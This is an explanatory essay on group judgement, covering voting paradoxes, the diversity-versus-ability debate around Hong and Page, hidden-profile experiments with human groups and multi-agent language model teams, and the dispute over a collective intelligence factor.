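Forecasts are a harder case. Douven asked 15 models for the probability of events that were settled only after the models' training data ended. He scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better and a constant answer of 50 percent scores 0.25. The plain mean of the models scored 0.313, worse than the constant answer. A formula that learned a weight for each model from older questions scored 0.241, slightly better than the constant answer. The weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how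 accurate it was. Nine of the 15 models got a negative weight, so the formula moved away from their forecasts. In a forecasting contest about new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that every combination tried did worse than the best single model.

### Consistent judges, inconsistent group

A vote can also go wrong without any shared mistakes. Suppose three judges hear a contract case. P stands for "the contract was valid" and Q for "the defendant broke it". The defendant is liable only if both are true.

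| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". This is the discursive dilemma.

Even a group of competent, independent judges can contradict itself. Suppose that P and Q are both true and that each judge has a 65 percent chance of being right about each, independently. The chance that a given judge accepts both is 0.65², or about 42 percent. Among 101 such judges, majorities will almost certainly accept P and accept Q, but there is a 94 percent chance that a majority rejects the conclusion "P and Q". With these accuracies, a larger group makes the contradiction more likely. The contradiction becomes unlikely in large groups only if each judge is also more likely than not to be right about the conclusion,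 which in this example requires an accuracy above 71 percent on each premise.

In 2002 Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a rule that

- works for every combination of consistent individual judgements,
- counts all members equally,
- settles each proposition by the members' judgements on that proposition alone, and in the same way for all propositions, and
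- always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

No rule can do all of this when the group has to judge P, Q and "P and Q".

The example of the three judges shows why. By the second and third conditions, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept P and one accepts its denial. The group must accept exactly one of these, so it must accept either every proposition with two supporters or every proposition with one. The propositions with two supporters are P, Q and the denial of "P and Q", which cannot all be true. Those with one are "P and Q", the denial of P and the denial of Q, which cannot all be true either.

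Dietrich and List prove a similar theorem for numerical estimates. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion.

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions. The table shows what each way out would mean for the defendant.

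| Way out | Verdict | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on P and Q, then derive the conclusion | Liable | Following the majority on the conclusion |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Not liable | Shared reasons for its verdict |
| Accept only what more than two thirds support | None | An answer to every question |
| Let one judge decide | That judge's | Equal votes |
| Choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from the judges' answers | Three-way tie | Settling each question separately |

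If accuracy is what matters, there is a strong case for voting on the premises. With the 101 judges above, it gives the right verdict almost every time, while a vote on the conclusion is wrong 94 percent of the time. But premise voting also lets judges get the verdict they favour by voting insincerely. Judge 2 believes that the contract was valid (P) and that the defendant did not break it (not Q). If she votes against P as well as Q, the majority rejects P and the defendant is not held liable. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked in this way, no rule that treats members and their opinions even-handedly and always gives consistent answers can prevent such manipulation.

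## Whether differences among members matter more than their ability

Voting and averaging help more when members make different errors. Some researchers have gone further and argued that a group should choose its members for their differences rather than their ability. Whether that is plausible depends on which differences they mean. Members can differ in

- their errors, as when one person overestimates a price and another underestimates it,
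- their information, as when two doctors have seen different test results,
- their methods, as when two doctors reason differently from the same results, or
- their demographic background, such as age, sex or ethnicity.

Members of a group can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. Two engineers from different continents may have learned the same method from the same textbook, and two sisters may have trained in different professions.

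### The arithmetic of a crowd's error

For averages, the value of different errors follows from an identity. Let the members' estimates be x₁ to xₙ, their mean c and the true value t. Each member's error has two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − c) + (c − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − t) + (c − t)².

Now average over the members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

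(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average member's squared error minus the variance of the estimates.

Suppose three people estimate 90, 100 and 140, and the truth is 105. Their mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The members' squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The variance of their estimates is 466.7, and 491.7 − 466.7 = 25. The crowd's squared error is far smaller than the members' average, but no smaller than that of the person who said 100.

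Adding variance makes a crowd more accurate only if the average squared error stays the same or rises by less than the variance does. If the third person says 170 instead of 140, the variance rises from 466.7 to 1,266.7, but the average squared error rises by more, to 1,491.7. The crowd's squared error is then 225, nine times what it was.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises the social scientist Scott Page for saying in a lecture that a crowd's error can be large only if its diversity is small. The example with 170 shows that both can be large at once. Romaniega adds that Page gets this right in a book, where he advises against simply picking the people whose predictions differ most.

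### A random team against a team of the best

The best-known argument for choosing group members for their differences rather than their ability is about differences in method. It comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their model represents a problem as a ring of 2,000 points, each a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a list of three different step lengths, each from 1 to 12. It checks the points those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one.

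In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues follow an agent with the steps (3, 8, 2) that starts at point 1987. Three points ahead, point 1990 has a lower value, so the agent stays. Eight points ahead, point 1995 has a higher value, so it moves there. From 1995 it can reach points 1997, 1998 and, past the end of the ring, point 3. All three have lower values, so it stops.

An agent's ability is its average result over all 2,000 starting points. A team works like a relay, in which each agent starts where the previous one got stuck, and the team stops when no member can find a higher point. Hong and Page compared the agents with the best individual scores with agents picked at random. These are the averages over 50 trials:

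| Team size | Longest possible step | Team of the best | Random team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 rings. The random team won on 97.6 percent of them.

The best agents do worse as a team because they are so similar. On one of Grim and colleagues' rings, all nine of the best agents had the steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible step lengths. Nine random agents would use about eleven on average. So when one of the best agents gets stuck, the others are likely to be stuck too.

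Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability", but the agents in their model hardly differ in ability. In a typical run, the best of the 1,320 possible agents scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3, so the members of a random team were almost as able as the best agents. Hong and Page also limit their claim to differences in method. They warn that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and less trust, even where members' backgrounds correlate with their methods.

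### The theorem and its premises

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that was meant to explain the simulation. It has four premises:

1. No agent ever exchanges a solution for a worse one.
2. No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. At every solution except the best one, at least one agent will move to a different solution.
4. One agent has a higher average score than any other.

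Agents are then drawn at random, and the same agent can be drawn many times. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents does better than a group of the N₁ best agents among N others drawn the same way.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with six agents picked by rolling a die. A random team of fifty, picked by fifty rolls, will almost certainly include all six. The "best fifty" are chosen from ten thousand rolls, which will pick the best agent far more than fifty times, so that team is fifty copies of the best agent. Copies get stuck wherever the original does. The theorem therefore compares all six agents, including the best one, with the best one alone.

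Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial. The best agent sometimes fails (premise 2), while the whole set of agents never gets stuck short of the best solution (premise 3). It follows immediately that the whole set does better.

She also found that premise 3 is too weak as Hong and Page wrote it. Suppose four solutions a, b, c and d have the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. One agent moves from a to d but stays at b and c. A second moves from a or b to c, and a third moves from a or c to b. Some agent moves from every solution except d, so the premises hold. But a team that starts at b or c never reaches d, and the three agents together do no better than the first alone.

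The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value. According to Romaniega, Daniel Kuehn, who defends the theorem, replied that a simple rule for breaking ties is enough. Romaniega answers that such a rule can choose between b and c, but no agent can get from either point to d. Requiring instead that some agent can always find a strictly better solution repairs the theorem, but makes its conclusion even more obvious.

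Premise 4, that there is a single best agent, matters more than it seems to. Hong and Page wrote that it will hold if no two solutions have the same value, but Romaniega gives a counterexample in which two agents tie for best and one of them can continue from wherever the other gets stuck. Together they always reach the best solution, so no random team can beat them.

Thompson objects to the treatment of copies because people do not behave this way. Ten copies of an algorithm for painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would probably divide the work. Hong and Page had already acknowledged that the best agents are identical because their version is simplified, and said that in a more general version the best agents are merely similar. Romaniega replies that the general version also has to assume this similarity.

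The theorem also does not apply to Hong and Page's introductory example, in which an employer can hire either the 20 best of 1,000 applicants or 20 at random. The proof needs enough random draws to include every agent needed to beat the best one, and then enough more to fill the other team with copies of the best agent. An employer cannot do this with a limited number of applicants who are all different people.

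Romaniega challenges premise 1 with his own theorem, "ability trumps diversity", which compares two groups. In the more diverse group, one agent makes one mistake, which is to exchange a particular solution for a worse one. Discussion ends if another agent reverses a change, so this group sometimes stops before reaching the best solution. The less diverse group makes no mistakes and always reaches it. The theorem shows that small changes in the premises can reverse the result, though Romaniega does not claim that it describes society.

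### Randomness, coverage and luck

These objections do not affect the simulation, which never depended on the theorem. The simulation does not even satisfy premise 3. As Thompson points out, every agent will get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest one is within reach. With steps of up to 20 on a ring of 2,000 points, the chance that it is within reach is only about 1 percent.

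Thompson instead attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Hong and Page had measured the difference between two agents by comparing their lists position by position. Thompson remarked that one could just as well call this measure "hostility". When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than the median random team.

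By Hong and Page's measure, the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as possible, although they use the same steps. In a convincing reply, Grim and colleagues instead built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible. These teams did significantly better than random ones, which suggests that the random teams did well because they had more methods to try.

Another problem is that the "best" agents were mostly lucky. The values are random, so there is nothing about the problem for an expert to know. When Holman and colleagues compared each agent's results on the two halves of a ring, results on one half explained only 1 percent of the variation in results on the other.

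So that expertise could matter, both groups of researchers made the rings smoother. They assigned random values to only some of the points and drew straight lines between them, so neighbouring points had similar values. With very slight smoothing, results on one half explained about 60 percent of the variation on the other. With more smoothing, they explained 85 to 92 percent, and the teams of the best usually beat the random teams by a small margin. In one of Grim and colleagues' comparisons, the scores were 0.760 and 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

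Allowing longer steps could also return the advantage to random teams. On rings with a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents won when steps could be at most 12 points long, but random teams won when the maximum was 24. When there are more step lengths to choose from, there are more methods that a team of similar agents will never try. Variety therefore seems most valuable when past success is a poor predictor of success on the next problem, or when there are many possible methods.

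### What survives

The model gives no general reason to prefer diversity to ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* goes further and concludes that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence about whether or when diversity beats ability.

Mayo-Wilson compares choosing a team of problem solvers with choosing a relay team, for which a coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. Hong and Page's results still support the more modest claim that picking the best individuals is not, by definition, right for every team. A small example from Romaniega shows why. It has four solutions, and the table shows where each agent ends up when it starts from each one.

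| Start | Value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average result | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agent 1 is the best, and agents 2 and 3 are equally good on their own, so individual test scores would not be enough to choose a partner for agent 1. Agent 2 is a much better partner because it can move from b to c, which lets the pair reach d from anywhere. Agent 3 can do nothing that agent 1 cannot already do. Page, in *Making the Difference*, uses the term superadditivity for the way methods can be worth more in combination than separately.

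### Mixing AI models

A developer building an AI team can combine different models or use the best one several times. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for mixing. Several open-weight models answered a question, then further models read all the answers and wrote improved ones. The mixture scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges the responses. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 57.5 percent.

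*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the mixture with repeated answers from the best model, a method called Self-MoA. It beat a mixture by 6.6 points on the same test. Li and colleagues argue that the mixture did worse because mixing often lowers the average quality of the answers. The identity for averages involves a similar trade-off, since a more varied crowd can still do worse if its members are less accurate.

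The 2026 experiments on votes and averages also provide limited support for mixing different models, because pooled answers were often no better than those of the best single model. Mixing makes more sense when the best model is unknown.

A group of different models may also find right answers that a vote among them does not select. But some of this gain comes from making several attempts, which the best model could have done alone.

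Copies of one model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents came online at the same time to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, a swarm of agents had to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

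These are anecdotes rather than measurements, and Anthropic did not give people the same tasks. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same model.

Giving copies of a model different roles does not remove the errors they share. A copy told to act as a chemist and a copy told to act as a lawyer have learned from the same training data, so if the model has learned something false about a drug, both start with that error. A role can change which facts an agent focuses on and which methods it tries. This may help the team search more widely, but it gives the agent no new facts. To contribute new facts, an agent needs something the others lack, such as a different document, a tool or the result of an experiment.

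Anthropic also tried assigning roles such as programmer, artistic director and play tester in its game-building test. The roles made little difference, but the games were so bad under every set of instructions that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Experience may do more than assigned roles to make copies different. In a separate test, 45 agents received identical instructions to look for security flaws in software, but as they worked, they built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw.

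## Facts that only some members hold

Members who know different things can give a group more facts than any one of them has, but only if they tell each other what they know. The standard test of whether they do is the hidden profile, a decision in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while facts known only to single members reveal the right one.

Suppose four school governors must choose Adams or Baker as head teacher, and every point in a candidate's favour counts equally. All four know the same good thing about Adams and the same three about Baker. Each also knows one more good thing about Adams that the others do not.

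| | Shared point for Adams | Private point for Adams | Shared points for Baker | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor 1 | Long experience | Raised exam results | Popular, good with budgets, interviewed well | Baker, 3 to 2 |
| Governor 2 | Long experience | Reduced truancy | The same three | Baker, 3 to 2 |
| Governor 3 | Long experience | Kept good teachers | The same three | Baker, 3 to 2 |
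| Governor 4 | Long experience | Rescued the maths department | The same three | Baker, 3 to 2 |
| All facts together | 1 | 4 | 3 | Adams, 5 to 3 |

The governors would all vote for Baker. Adding up their scores does not help, because it counts each shared fact four times and so gives Baker 12 points and Adams 8. Giving more weight to confident voters does not help either, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar case about a criminal suspect. The governors have to tell each other the facts behind their scores.

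### The student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had four unattractive features, but Candidate A had eight attractive ones and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read all of this information, while in others each member read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, a different two for each person.

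Of the 18 groups whose members had read all the information, 83 percent chose A. Only 18 percent of the 38 groups with split information did, although the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. In the groups whose descriptions favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 percent of members before the discussion to 75 percent after it, and support for A fell from 25 to 20 percent.

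Seven groups with split information chose A, but each included at least two members who had favoured A from the start, so there is little sign that any group discovered A's merits by talking.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a meta-analysis in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, but they did not necessarily make better decisions.

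### Why private facts have little effect

Chance explains part of this. As Stasser and Titus point out, the more people know a fact, the more likely it is that one of them will mention it. Suppose each governor has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. The chance that somebody mentions a particular shared fact is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, while the chance for a private fact is only 30 percent, because only one governor knows it. A governor needs to hear at least two of the other three private facts before Adams comes out ahead, and there is about a 22 percent chance that she will. So most governors would stick with Baker even if all of them were perfectly open-minded.

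Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than private ones, but the results suggest that only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

People also defend their first preference. They more easily remember the facts that support it, and they feel that others expect them to argue for it. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who started with the most support, alone or tied. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites this tendency as a reason for the failures in the meta-analysis.

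If this is right, groups should do better when their members begin by disagreeing. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded, and initial disagreement improved the decisions. Stasser and Titus had looked for this effect and not found it, but they compared 2 successes in 17 groups with 5 in 21, too few to conclude much.

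A third explanation is that private facts are less credible because no one else in the group can confirm them. Shared arguments also come up more often, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to allow for repetition. Three colleagues who repeat a line from the same file can seem to be confirming it independently. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had some clues that the others lacked. Perhaps people find it easier to voice or believe an unconfirmed clue among acquaintances.

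### AI agents have the same difficulty

Anthropic tested its own models on hidden profiles in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job applicants or properties, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models chose correctly between 17 and 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

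Anthropic concludes that performance rises with the model's intelligence. It also warns against simply making agents more willing to believe a lone report, because that would make them easier to deceive.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. Of these, 57 came from 200 drafts written by a language model. The researchers kept the drafts that agents got right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own share. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents who had all the facts. The best groups, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent. Groups running GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion.

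One task shows a difficulty the governors did not have. Four agents must choose a place of refuge, and one option lies across a bridge. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Each fact seems fairly harmless by itself, so neither agent has much reason to press it, but together the facts rule out the bridge.

On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

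| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts only, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents gained about as much from discussion as the people did, and both performed much worse than they could have with all the facts.

The groups could have failed because agents never disclosed the decisive facts or because they reasoned badly from them. To find out, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3 to 98.2 percent, so the agents could reason well from the facts once they had them. Adding a secretary who summarised the discussion after each round helped much less, especially with GPT-4.1 (24.1 percent), presumably because the secretary could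 only summarise facts that agents had already mentioned.

Asking members to share what they knew was not enough either. On the three tasks in the table, GPT-4.1 groups reached 37 percent when told that members had different information, and 47 percent when told to share all of it. Longer discussions did not reliably help, and larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the researchers used only five to seven tasks for most group sizes.

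### Passing on facts instead of opinions

If disclosure is the problem, what agents tell each other should matter more than how much they talk. He and colleagues tested this on HiddenBench with four copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B. In debates and on the "blackboard", a message board open to all members, the agents exchanged answers and reasons. In "fact forwarding", they could pass on only their own private facts, word for word. "Shared context" attached everyone's facts to a common record and also let agents add comments.

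| What the agents did | Accuracy | Pass@n at the same budget | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard | 36.9% | 70.0% | −33.1 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% | −1.5 |
| Debate, three rounds, told that the facts were split | 84.1% | 73.2% | +10.9 |
| Shared context | 88.1% | 69.1% | +19.0 |
| Fact forwarding | 95.9% | 64.9% | +31.0 |
| Shared context and forwarding | 97.2% | 64.4% | +32.8 |

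Every group in the table beat a majority vote with the same budget, but that is easy here because agents with only part of the facts mostly vote for the wrong option. Pass@n is much harder to beat, because with three options and a budget for six to eleven independent agents, at least one will often pick the right option.

Fact forwarding was more accurate than debate and used fewer resources. He et al. explain that messages in a debate carry conclusions drawn from partial facts, and that readers adopt those conclusions instead of asking for the facts they lack. In one shared-context group, an argument misled even a member who already had every fact.

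Forwarding also beat pass@n with two other models, by 16 and 18 points. But the software helped the agents by checking each forwarded line against the task's list of facts, and a real team would not have such a list.

### Why a group can beat every selection rule

When the four governors exchange their facts, they choose Adams every time. Each governor working alone chooses Baker, as would anyone else who knew only the shared facts and one of the private ones. Pass@n is therefore zero for every n, so no rule that selects among their individual answers can return Adams.

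More generally, let q be the chance that an agent with all the facts answers correctly. There are two cases.

- Every member has all the facts. An independent agent is then already right with probability q, so pass@n is at least q. Exchanging facts cannot raise the group above q, because it tells nobody anything new, so it cannot take the group past pass@n.
- The facts are split. An independent agent can then be right far less often than q. A group that pools its facts perfectly, and reasons from them as well as one fully informed agent, beats pass@n whenever q is greater than pass@n.

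On HiddenBench, an agent given all the facts and the same budget was right 94.2 percent of the time. At the budget used for fact forwarding, pass@n was 64.9 percent, so pooling alone could add 29 points, and the groups gained 31.

This argument covers only the exchange of facts. By exchanging ideas, members who all know the same things might still reach an answer that none of them would have reached alone. He et al. found little sign of this. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where every agent saw the whole question, groups using the blackboard scored 3.9 points below pass@n, and groups using two-round debate scored 4.9 points below it. On six benchmarks of this kind, debate and two other methods of collaboration never beat an equal-budget vote. These results are good evidence about the methods tested, but they do not prove that no conversation could do better.

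Information can also be split among agents because there is too much for any one of them to read. In a test called DocSweep, every agent could open any document, but no agent had enough actions to open all the relevant ones. When groups organised themselves, their members opened many of the same documents, and the groups answered 20 percent of the questions. When the researchers gave three agents separate shares of the reading and a fourth the job of combining their findings, the score was 93 percent, far above pass@n.

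### Hubs that the agents built themselves

He and colleagues also asked whether identical agents would organise the pooling without instructions. Each of four agents could read only one message from another member, but could give this allowance away. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact. That agent became a hub and answered about as well as one that had started with all the facts.

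| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost, in independent agents | Compared with pass@n, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers allowed | 49.6% | 20.3 | −30.0 |
| Transfers allowed | 67.7% | 21.3 | −12.4 |
| Transfers allowed, with planning first | 82.2% | 18.3 | +3.7 |
| Researchers chose the hub | 86.3% | 11.3 | +13.0 |

Allowing transfers raised accuracy by 18 points. Even with planning, the groups still did not clearly beat pass@n, because their lead of 3.7 points is within the margin of error. Agents used many tokens negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub, enough for about 20 independent attempts.

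The 18-point gain is also relative to a group severely handicapped by the reading limit. Without that limit, the same model reached 95.9 percent by forwarding facts. Forming hubs may also be unusual, since only Qwen3.8-27B did so regularly among the six models tested. One other formed hubs in fewer than 5 percent of runs, and the remaining four never did.

### Learning to pool

Groups can also learn to disclose more. He and colleagues had a model write new hidden profiles and let groups work on 501 of them. They trained the model only on opening messages in which an agent stated all its private facts and took no position, then repeated the process with messages from the improved model. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between groups and pass@n for untrained agents on 196 other tasks.

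| Model | Untrained | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 | −2.8 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.9 | +20.1 | +28.4 |

A control version of the smaller model received the same second round of training, but on messages from the untrained model. It ended 3.3 points below pass@n, so the better messages mattered, not just the extra training. In a related run on HiddenBench, the first round of training made members better at pooling facts but not at reasoning from them. An agent given all the facts was as accurate as before (about 93 percent), while groups improved by 17.7 points on tasks that such an agent could solve.

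Longer runs brought further but smaller gains. On another set of hidden profiles, groups of the smaller model went from 51 to 89 percent over five generations, while the cost of running them fell from about that of 14 independent agents to that of 8. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same tasks to choose among candidate models. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, the score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25 over six generations. Groups also improved from 61 to 95 percent at planning how to stack blocks, but single agents improved greatly on that task too, so the result is weak evidence of better teamwork.

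He and colleagues describe the training as free of teachers and human-written answers, but it did need a check on each output. In the five-generation run, an answer passed if it matched the choice of at least three of four untrained agents who had all the facts. An organisation whose facts are scattered would have to gather them in one place before it could run that check.

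## Whether the members' ability predicts the group's

Pooling facts is only one thing a group can do well or badly. Individuals who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have something similar, and whether it comes from having intelligent members.

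Woolley and colleagues ran two studies with 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In the first, the groups thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, reasoned about a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text against the clock (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*). Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which they named c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores in one study and 44 percent in the other.

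A factor of this kind is roughly a weighted average of a group's scores, with whatever weights capture most of the differences between groups. It summarises correlations and doesn't explain them. The 43 percent also sounds more impressive than it is. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for a share of

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the total variation. With five unrelated tasks this is already 20 percent. With five tasks that correlate at 0.27, the average in a later analysis by the same team, it is 42 percent. But a correlation of 0.27 means that a group's score on one task accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation on another (0.27²).

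Groups with a high c also did better on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 when the task was a computer game of checkers and 0.28 when it was an architectural design. Members' intelligence correlated only weakly with c, at 0.15 for the average member and 0.19 for the most intelligent one. Groups had a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if they took roughly equal turns in conversation, and if they included more women. Having more women seemed to matter only because women did better on the eyes test.

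### The dispute over c

Woolley's team has found c repeatedly. In a 2014 replication, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the first factor accounted for 49 percent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 percent among groups that could only type to each other.

By late 2019, every independent attempt to reproduce c had failed partly or completely. Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that c explained little of how groups performed. Bates and Gupta did find a single factor, but members' average IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. If they are right, c mostly reflects the members' own intelligence.

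In 2021 Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied with a much larger analysis that combined 22 of the team's own studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. In this analysis, c accounted for 44 percent of the variation. With a sample this large, the correlations between tasks are unlikely to be due to chance. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) note in *High-performing teams* that the analysis covered only studies that used the team's own online tests and left out other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

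How well c and IQ predict a group's later performance matters more to someone choosing members. Earlier meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and their group's performance. A previous review that Rowe and colleagues summarise found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on separate tasks, so by these figures c predicts no better than IQ. The same review found a correlation of only 0.06 for IQ in studies that had also measured c, but that estimate comes from five samples and is very uncertain.

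A correlation of 0.28 is modest. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a group whose members are more intelligent than average has about a 59 percent chance of performing better than average, compared with 50 percent if intelligence made no difference. When studies form groups at random, the correlation may understate the importance of ability, because the groups differ less in average ability than individuals do in ability. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among individuals, but the averages of random groups of four have a standard deviation of 7.5.

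The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity. Rowe and colleagues gave 85 students in 29 groups tasks based on individual intelligence tests. Two factors, corresponding to reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge, fitted the results better than one. Individual and collective scores predicted marks on group assignments about equally well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47, though the sample is too small for these figures to be precise. In *High-performing teams*, none of Woolley's three predictors had a significant effect, but groups with more conscientious members did somewhat better.

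Blanchard and colleagues studied 105 pairs of students. On a set of visual puzzles, members working alone averaged 69 percent and pairs averaged 80 percent. On arithmetic trick questions, the averages were 48 and 70 percent, but on these each pair answered the same questions its members had just tried alone, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. Blanchard and colleagues say that ability and confidence matter equally to a good pair, and that social sensitivity matters a little. They also point out that the eyes test partly measures vocabulary. Its link with c may therefore partly reflect members' intelligence.

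### When truth wins

Even if average ability matters only modestly, a group might still do well by following its most capable member. Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group is right whenever at least one member is. Such a group's accuracy would equal its members' pass@n. For this to happen, the other members must recognise the right answer when they see it. A problem is demonstrable to the extent that they can.

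Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018) measured this in *The more the merrier?* with two puzzles that were equally hard to solve, though one was easier to check. In one puzzle, people had to draw a closed loop through a network that visited every point exactly once. The other used a game in which two players take turns moving through a network without revisiting a point, and whoever cannot move loses. People had to choose a move that guaranteed a win. Fewer than one in five solved either puzzle. Everyone then saw a correct solution, a wrong one and their own, and judged each.

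| People who had not solved the puzzle | Loop | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct solution | 88% | 36% |
| Rejected the wrong solution | 94% | 45% |

Anyone can check a loop by tracing it with a finger, but checking a winning move means working through every reply the opponent could make, which is about as hard as finding the move.

Demonstrability also determines whether a larger group helps. Let s be the chance that a member solves the problem and v the chance that a non-solver recognises the correct solution. If solvers always recognise it, the share of members who accept it is

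s + v(1 − s).

For the loop, with s at about 18 percent, this is 0.18 + 0.88 × 0.82, or 90 percent. For the game it is 0.18 + 0.36 × 0.82, or just under 48 percent. As in Condorcet's theorem, a large group will almost certainly accept the solution to the loop and reject the solution to the game. A small group, however, may contain nobody who has solved the puzzle. In simulations by Amir and colleagues, groups did best on the game with 12 members and got worse beyond that.

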